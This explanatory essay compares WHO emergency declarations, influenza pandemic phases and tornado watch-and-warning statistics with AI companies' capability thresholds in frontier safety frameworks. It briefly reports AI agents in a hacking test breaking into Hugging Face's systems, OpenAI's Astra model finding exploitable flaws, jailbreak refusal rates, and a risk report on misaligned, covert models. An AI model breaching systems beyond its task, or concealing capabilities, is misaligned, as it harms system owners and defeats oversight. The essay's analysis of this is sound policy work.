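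A nurse or district officer who has the weekly case count and the population can work out which threshold has been reached without waiting for a national committee. Reaching the lower threshold also requires specific actions, and little is lost by taking them if the epidemic never comes. The AI equivalent would be a lower threshold score on a dangerous-capability test, at which the developer would have to investigate further and start preparing safeguards.

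Even the meningitis alert begins with patients, but WHO's *Quality criteria for the evaluation of climate-informed early warning systems* (2021) describes systems that can begin before anyone is ill. Health agencies monitor the weather and start actively looking for cases when they forecast dangerous conditions. Uganda, for example, has used satellites to predict the heavy rain that lets mosquitoes multiply, according to Shen and colleagues. These systems are the closest thing in public health to a tornado watch. But WHO cautions that good climate data are often unavailable to the people who need them, and that agencies have to balance warning too much against warning too little.

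### When a country must notify WHO

At the international level, judgement largely replaces numerical thresholds. The International Health Regulations apply to 196 countries and territories, known as States Parties, and Annex 2 of the regulations contains four questions for national officials who have found a possible international threat:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
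3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Officials can skip the questions for smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, because a single case is enough to require notification. They must always work through the questions for certain other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

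The fourth question concerns other countries' possible reactions, which also give a government a reason not to report the event. The threshold for notification is deliberately low. A notification lets WHO check the facts and offer help while the event may still be small. It does not declare an emergency or tell the public to do anything.

### One declaration, yes or no

WHO's main global alert is the public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations define it as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's director-general makes this yes-or-no decision after considering the evidence, the views of the affected country and the advice of an emergency committee of outside experts.

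On 17 May 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency after considering each of the criteria. The day before, there were eight confirmed cases in Ituri, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Tedros considered the event extraordinary partly because the high share of positive samples pointed to a much larger outbreak than had been detected, and because the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. It had already spread internationally, since two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. The response also needed international coordination.

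According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a director-general had declared such an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days later and agreed. By then there were almost 600 suspected cases.

An earlier Ebola epidemic in the same region shows how much discretion the criteria leave. Committees advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, although the epidemic had killed about 1,400 people by the June meeting. In April the committee argued that a declaration would bring no added benefit, but benefit is not one of the criteria. WHO declared the emergency in July 2019, after a case reached Goma, a city with an international airport. The committee may have been right that a declaration would achieve little, but its reasoning made it hard for outsiders to predict what would trigger one.

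A yes-or-no alert also has to cover countries in very different positions. In 2026, WHO dealt with this by attaching separate advice for three groups. It told the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda to activate their emergency systems, isolate patients, trace their contacts and screen departing travellers. It told countries that shared a land border with either of them to arrange laboratory access and set up rapid response teams. It told all other countries to keep borders open and inform travellers. In effect, people in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were under a warning, people in neighbouring countries were under a watch, and most of the world did little more than monitor.

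The advice also included a trigger for moving between the groups. A country that found even a suspected case was to treat it as a health emergency and begin isolation and contact tracing within 24 hours. WHO separately rated the risk as high within the affected countries and their region and low for the world.

### The pandemic emergency

In 2024, WHO's member states agreed to add a higher level, the pandemic emergency. According to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), the change took effect on 19 September 2025. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organization of developing countries, reports that the United States formally rejected the amendments and is not bound by them. A few other countries also rejected them, mainly citing national sovereignty.

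A pandemic emergency must first qualify as a public health emergency of international concern, and the cause must be a communicable disease. The event must then meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
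- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" let WHO act before hospitals are full, so the new level depends on both severity and a forecast. WHO decided in May 2026, and again in August, that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify for it. The epidemic was lethal and had crossed a border, but it had not spread widely across several countries.

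Draft amendments also included a lower level, an "early action alert", which would have let the director-general issue advice about an event that was not yet an emergency. The final text left it out. WHO can still publish news of an outbreak and share information with governments, but it has no formal global watch level of its own.

### Emergencies in force in December 2026

Two emergencies are in force, for polio and for Ebola. An emergency for mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, ended in September 2025.

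The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* dates the polio emergency from 5 May 2014. The polio emergency committee met for the 46th time on 30 September 2026, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, an advice page for British travellers. After twelve years the word "extraordinary" has lost much of its force, although polio remains a threat as long as the virus can return to countries that have eliminated it.

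The Ebola emergency is growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. The director-general extended the emergency the next day. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths a week later. Kenya and Nigeria, which had also confirmed cases, have each begun a 42-day countdown to the end of their outbreaks. Health workers monitor each contact for 21 days, and the countdown lasts twice as long, which leaves time for a missed infection to appear. A national outbreak can therefore end by a fixed rule while the international emergency continues at the director-general's discretion.

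### The influenza pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, laboratories in the United States identified a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, and Mexico reported outbreaks of severe respiratory illness. WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern on 25 April. It also had a separate scale for influenza, with six phases that governments had built into their pandemic plans:

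| Phase | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals was known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal virus had infected people |
| 3 | People had fallen ill singly or in small clusters, without sustained spread between people |
| 4 | The virus was spreading between people well enough to cause community outbreaks |
| 5 | There were sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
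| 6 | There were also sustained community outbreaks in a country in another WHO region |

The phases measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people, so a mild virus and a deadly one would reach phase 6 under the same criteria. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. In May, several governments, including the United Kingdom's and Japan's, urged WHO to consider severity before going further, because they expected most cases to be mild and feared an excessive response. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries and 144 deaths, WHO declared phase 6. Margaret Chan, then director-general, described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

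WHO described the 2009 pandemic as moderate, but its declaration of phase 6 still brought into force some of the vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed years earlier. The contracts had made sense at the time because vaccine production takes months, manufacturers had limited capacity, and officials were mainly worried about H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. But the 2009 virus turned out to be much less deadly, and many people declined the vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than one in ten residents and cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010.

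Critics then accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. They pointed out that in May 2009 it had removed from its website a description of pandemics that referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In June 2010, the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic advice had received money from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. That same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

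Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in the decision. WHO said the phrase on the website had never been part of the formal criteria, which concerned only spread, and that it had repeatedly told the public most patients recovered without treatment. It said it had withheld the committee members' names to protect them from outside pressure, and it published the names after the pandemic ended.

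An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticized the secrecy, called the phase structure needlessly complex, and said WHO had lacked a consistent way to measure and describe severity.

The evidence supports the review more than it supports the harshest critics. By June 2009 the virus plainly met the conditions for phase 6, and WHO would have had to depart from its own rules to avoid saying so. The pandemic was not trivial, either. Researchers later estimated that it killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000), most of them under 65. That is close to the lower end of the 290,000 to 650,000 deaths that Yang and colleagues give for a normal year of seasonal influenza, but seasonal influenza mostly kills older people.

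The worst fault was that some governments had tied large vaccine orders, meant for a severe pandemic, to phase 6, which recorded only geographical spread. Waiting for good data on severity would have lost them weeks of production, but they could have used phase 6 to reserve capacity and based the size of the final order on the first reliable hospital data. People who write AI laws and contracts could repeat the mistake if they use a label from a company's framework as a trigger without checking what it measures.

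WHO replaced the six phases in 2013 with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also separated the global phases from national action, so that each government was to assess the risk to its own population and respond accordingly, even if the global phase had not changed. WHO also began developing a way to assess severity from how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how heavily it burdens health services. Governments gained more freedom to respond in proportion to the risk, but they could no longer rely on WHO's phase to decide when to begin.

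## When to act: missed events, false alarms and the cost of acting early

In 2009, the European governments whose vaccine orders depended on phase 6 ended up with far more vaccine than people wanted. If the virus had been as deadly as H5N1 bird flu, a government that waited would have made the worse mistake. Lowering an alert threshold reduces the number of missed events but produces more false alarms. The right level depends on how much harm each error would do, and on whether people will still respond after several false alarms.

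### Hits, misses and false alarms

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, built a simulated winter for an experiment on weather decisions. On each of 60 nights, a road manager sees a temperature forecast and decides whether to salt the roads. A computer program recommends salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. The results fall into four groups:

| | Freezing night | No freezing |
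|---|---|---|
| Program recommended salt | 16 hits | 29 false alarms |
| Program did not recommend salt | 2 misses | 13 all clears |

The probability of detection is the share of events that an alert preceded (hits divided by hits plus misses). Here it is 16 out of 18, or 89%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that no event followed (false alarms divided by hits plus false alarms). Here it is 29 out of 45, or 64%.

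Either number is easy to improve alone. A program that recommended salt every night would detect every freeze, and one that recommended it only on the coldest night of the year would have almost no false alarms. Forecasters therefore report the two together. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* for Canada also combines them in a critical success index, which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. None of these measures uses the all clears, which suits tornado forecasting because nobody can sensibly count the times when there was no warning and no tornado.

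### The record of US tornado warnings

The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings and 643 watches for tornadoes or severe thunderstorms in 2025, according to a presentation by its director (Graham, 2026). The service aims to keep false alarms to at most 71% of its tornado warnings. At that rate, no tornado would have followed about 2,140 of the 2025 warnings.

The best recent assessment is *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), which the Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned. It covers data up to fiscal year 2022.

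| Measure | Goal | Record since fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | At least 72% | Goal not met |
| False alarm ratio | At most 71% | Goal met in 9 of 12 years |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Goal not met; about 8 minutes since 2017 |

Even eight minutes slightly overstates the lead time. The service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments, calculates the lead time for each, counts unwarned segments as zero and takes the average. In December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas and Fort Worth area stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and forecasters issued the warning seven minutes after it touched down. People at the start of its path had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because people farther along had some. The service's public documents, however, described lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado. Bewley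 and colleagues found that the average since 2017 would be 0.85 minutes shorter on that simpler definition, or about seven minutes.

The average also understates how well forecasters do on the strongest tornadoes, where warnings matter most. The service has met its 13-minute goal for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher since 2008, but weaker tornadoes make up 97% of the total and pull the average down. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) note in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official measures are the same for tornadoes of every intensity, and that a miss in an empty field counts as much as a miss in a city.

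LeClerc cites research in which the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 25% to 75% between 1986 and 2004, and the average lead time rose from 5 minutes to 13. After 2011 both measures declined. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why, but they cite an explanation from Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one in Joplin, forecasters apparently tried to reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes, but the false alarm ratio improved only slightly.

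### The cost-loss rule

Whether that was a good exchange depends on what a false alarm costs and what a miss costs. Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the event has probability p. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the event occurs. Someone who doesn't protect loses L if the event occurs, so the average loss is p × L. Protection is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, which means when

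p > C/L.

LeClerc credits this type of problem to a 1952 paper by Thompson. In the simulated winter, salting the roads costs $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $5,000. The manager should therefore salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20% (1,000/5,000). LeClerc also programmed versions of the advice with thresholds of 10%, 30% and 40%. The last column of the table shows what a manager who always followed the advice would have paid over the 60 nights.

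| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Probability of detection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | 100% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | 89% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | 67% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | 39% | $70,000 |

At the threshold with the lowest total cost, nearly two-thirds of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. The 40% threshold had the best false alarm ratio but the worst result, because the manager saved $1,000 on each false alarm avoided and paid an extra $4,000 for each additional miss. Setting the threshold too low cost much less than setting it too high. The 10% threshold cost only $1,000 more than the best one.

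The same reasoning explains why a false alarm ratio of around 70% can be acceptable for tornadoes. When a warning is issued, there is roughly a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. The chance at any one house is far lower, but sheltering is still sensible because half an hour in a basement is a tiny burden compared with a death. Moving hospital patients is a bigger burden and carries its own risks, so hospital managers might reasonably want stronger evidence. WHO likewise advises health agencies to consider how costly and disruptive the response would be when deciding how readily to warn.

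A single public threshold can't suit everyone, since people have different costs and losses. If the alert includes a probability, each person or organization can compare it with their own ratio of C to L.

The rule is harder to use for rare catastrophes. If the loss would be 10,000 times the cost of protection, the rule implies acting at a probability of 0.01%. Forecasters can check a 20% forecast against hundreds of past nights, but AI alerts have no track record, and nobody could tell from experience whether a probability of 0.01% should have been 0.1%. The rule still helps because people have to state how large they think the loss would be and how much they would pay to avoid it. It also shows that waiting until a dangerous outcome is more likely than not would mean acting far too late.

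### Adding a level for preparation

The cost-loss rule has only two choices, to protect or not. A watch adds a third, which is to spend a little on preparation while waiting for better information. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely that information is to arrive in time.

Suppose that an event would cause a loss of 100 if nobody did anything about it. There are three choices today:

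- Full protection now costs 20 and reduces the loss to 10 if the event occurs.
- Preparation costs 2. If confirmation comes in time, late protection costs another 10 and reduces the loss to 10.
- Doing nothing yet costs nothing today. If confirmation comes in time, late protection still costs 10, but without preparation it only reduces the loss to 50.

If confirmation doesn't come in time, the loss is 100, with or without preparation. For simplicity, we assume that confirmation never comes for an event that won't happen.

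Let p be the probability of the event, and suppose there is a 70% chance of timely confirmation if the event is on its way. With timely confirmation, the event costs someone who has prepared 20 (10 for late protection and 10 in remaining losses). Without it, the event costs 100, whether or not they have prepared. The average cost if the event happens is therefore 14 + 30 = 44 for someone who has prepared. For someone who has not, late protection and the remaining loss come to 60, so the average is 42 + 30 = 72. If the chance of timely confirmation is only 20%, the averages are 84 and 92.

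| Choice today | Expected cost with a 70% chance of timely confirmation | Expected cost with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 72p | 92p |
| Prepare | 2 + 44p | 2 + 84p |
| Full protection | 20 + 10p | 20 + 10p |

With a 70% chance of confirmation, preparing has a lower expected cost than doing nothing when 2 + 44p < 72p, or p > 2/28 (about 0.07). Full protection has a lower expected cost than preparing when 20 + 10p < 2 + 44p, or p > 18/34 (about 0.53). Between those probabilities, preparing is the best choice. At p = 0.3, for example, its expected cost is 15.2, compared with 21.6 for doing nothing and 23 for full protection.

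Preparation also makes it reasonable to delay full protection. Without the option to prepare, full protection would be the best choice above a probability of about 0.32, where 20 + 10p is less than 72p. With that option, full protection can wait until about 0.53. A watch therefore prompts people to act earlier and also keeps them from moving to full protection too soon.

If the chance of timely confirmation is 20%, preparing beats doing nothing only when p is above 2/8, or 0.25. Full protection beats doing nothing once p is above 20/82, or about 0.24, and it remains better than preparing at higher values of p, so there is no middle band where preparing is the best choice. With these costs, that band exists only if the chance of timely confirmation is above about 20.5%. If the chance is above 90%, early full protection is never the best choice, even for an event that is certain to happen.

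A watch is worth having only if a warning can follow while protection is still possible, and if people have prepared in ways that make protective action taken after the warning work better.

Tornado alerts meet both conditions fairly well. The Storm Prediction Center aims to issue a watch at least two hours before the first tornado, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), and a family that has picked a shelter can reach it within minutes of a warning. Consistent with this, the economists Simmons and Sutter find that watches have no direct effect on casualties but help to save lives as part of the warning process (*Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, 2011, quoted by TraderPlanet).

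They also find that warnings with lead times of up to 15 minutes reduce casualties, but that longer lead times bring no further reduction. Longer notice might still help people who need more time to reach safety, such as those who have to leave a mobile home and find another shelter. In March 2025, forecasters using an experimental system called Warn-on-Forecast alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's (NSSL) *2025 In a Flash* (2025). That alert was based on a forecast rather than a detection, so it blurs the line between a watch and a warning.

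For an AI developer, confirmation might be a test result showing that a new model has a dangerous ability. Preparation might mean designing stronger security, booking outside testers and building filters that the company could switch on later. This preparation would be worth the money if the tests were reliable and the company could finish its protections before anyone misused or stole the model. If the tests often missed the ability, or the remaining security work took too long, the company would be in the second column of the table, and it should skip the watch and pay for full protection at a fairly low probability. A buffer below the capability threshold and faster security work can each improve the chance that confirmation comes in time.

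### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The calculations so far assume that people respond to the tenth alert as readily as to the first. If false alarms make people stop responding, each false alarm does harm beyond the wasted protection, and the threshold should be higher.

For years most field research suggested that this "cry wolf" effect was weak or absent. LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations in which most people who had left home unnecessarily said they would leave again. Then Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Using a regression to hold other factors constant, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher recent false alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by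 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

This effect is substantial and concerns actual casualties rather than opinions. But casualty records don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that a regression doesn't account for.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews with households, conducted soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The published coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

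People's beliefs about false alarms did not explain the difference. Nearly 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' perception of it, and their perception did not predict whether they took action. Perhaps false alarms affect people's habits without their keeping count, or perhaps something else about those counties was responsible. The 804 interviews came from only 17 places, so they cover at most 17 different false alarm ratios. Only 11% of sampled households responded.

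A larger study reached a different conclusion. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States. It also found that residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and that perceived and actual false alarm ratios were unrelated. But a county's actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act.

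Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties because researchers can assign false alarms at random. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the results of the road-salting experiment, which had 354 participants after exclusions. Each received advice based on one of the four thresholds, or a forecast with no advice. Some also saw the probability of freezing. As the false alarm ratio fell from 68% to 53%, average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as saying that, to their knowledge, this was the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate.

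Participants followed the advice most closely at the 20% and 30% thresholds, and less closely at both extremes. But they trusted the forecasts most at the 40% threshold, even though the advice there missed 11 of the 18 freezes and would have cost the most to follow. An agency that judged its alerts by how much the public trusted them could therefore set its threshold too high.

Showing participants the probability worked better than reducing false alarms. Among people with the 20% threshold, it lowered the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991 and increased compliance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. The participants were psychology students who made a whole winter's decisions in one session and learned the result of each immediately, so the exact figures would not carry over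 to a town under a tornado warning. The comparison is still useful because both groups faced the same artificial conditions.

Together, the studies make it likely that frequent false alarms reduce response somewhat, at least in some places. They don't support accepting many more misses to avoid false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties, so forecasters would gain little by trading one for the other.

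People may also care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause. The National Weather Service had no regular way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why. An authority that issued a handful of AI watches a year could easily publish its reasons with each one and, if the danger did not appear, explain why afterwards.

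## What AI companies' capability thresholds trigger

An AI company with a frontier safety framework handles nearly every step itself, from deciding which abilities are dangerous and testing its own models for them to announcing the result and carrying out the response. A weather service, by contrast, sets the alert level and mostly leaves the response to other people.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and a web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that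 speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model without extra protections might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have two each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | The model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
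| Response | Maintain or improve current protections, known as ASL-3 | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before any outside release |
| Upper threshold | The model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | The model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
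| Response | Extend the protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and contribute to pandemic preparedness |
| Evidence | No fixed tests; staff argue the case in a Risk Report | Automated tests with scores set in advance, deeper studies if needed, then an overall judgement |
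| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |

The two companies' lower thresholds describe almost the same level of capability, and both companies respond with protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters.

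The responses differ much more at the upper threshold. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. Anthropic promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 more widely. It lists the stronger measures it thinks are necessary separately, as recommendations for the whole industry.

Both companies also need a baseline for judging how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For its upper threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the weakness of the basic EARS rule for disease counts, where a slow rise becomes part of the baseline.

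The wording still leaves much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that the High level could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" has the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggested a figure, a chance of success above 10%.

Neither company relies on a test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a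 model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its staff now assess the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

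These decisions resemble a WHO emergency declaration more than a river reaching flood stage, because an outsider can't work out the level from a published number. The people who do the measuring therefore matter a great deal, and it is disputed whether OpenAI still has its team for this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

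In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set a single critical capability level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before the general release of such a model, staff must make a written case that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and one of the company's governance bodies must accept that case.

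### Severity levels with safeguards attached

AI companies' capability thresholds are mainly severity levels. OpenAI bases its High and Critical levels on the risk of severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's upper biological threshold likewise concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A High rating indicates roughly what a model could help people do, but not whether an attack is likely this year.

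Companies can also change how severe a danger must be to meet a threshold. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the upper biological threshold at models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. In May, the company lowered the required damage to the scale of COVID-19, but it also required that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold may therefore exclude a model that only speeds up an expert team.

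OpenAI's framework also has something like a certainty level. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company will start work on the safeguards before any formal decision. It also requires extra protections during development for a model it forecasts will reach Critical. This is close to a watch, but it has no name or stated probability, and OpenAI promises public disclosures for major releases rather than for forecasts.

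### The first Critical model

OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time in August 2026, for cyberattack capabilities. A model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

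By 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was the concern about Astra, and the other was an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

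OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer that ran it. OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving prohibited help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

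The announcements of 7 August and 1 September worked rather like a watch and a warning. The severity stayed the same while the certainty rose, and OpenAI used the time between the announcements to prepare. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act before it is certain.

It also exposed a weakness in the promised response, which is the same for a Critical model in biology. OpenAI's rule was to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI itself set the standard for continuing. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it had still only planned the update. Some training of Astra continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI then judged for itself that the safeguards it had designed were good enough.

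### AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which require stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined, but promised to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the one below.

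A biosafety level matches containment to the harm an organism could do, and doesn't indicate whether a leak is likely this week. ASLs were also severity levels from the start, matching safeguards to the harm a model could do.

The changelog in Anthropic's current policy shows how the company moved away from a single scale of safety levels. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, whereas the term had previously also described models. This let it attach safeguards to a particular ability instead of a whole class of models. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might, for example, be excellent at assisting a virologist but poor at hacking, so a single level would be too low for one danger or too high for the other.

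In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. Eight days later it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may well be sound, but changing a standard so soon before it applies makes it harder for outsiders to trust.

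Version 3.0, in February 2026, stopped listing controls for future levels. Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid", and it keeps the name ASL-3 only for protections that already exist. For more capable models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that using or stealing the model would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains such an argument about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

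Anthropic has a reasonable case for this change, since nobody in 2023 could have listed the right defences against the attacks of 2026. But outsiders can check a list of controls much more easily than an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it paused while other companies continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to decide that a model had crossed a threshold, because that decision could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Governments can have a similar incentive not to notify WHO of an outbreak, because they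 fear travel and trade restrictions.

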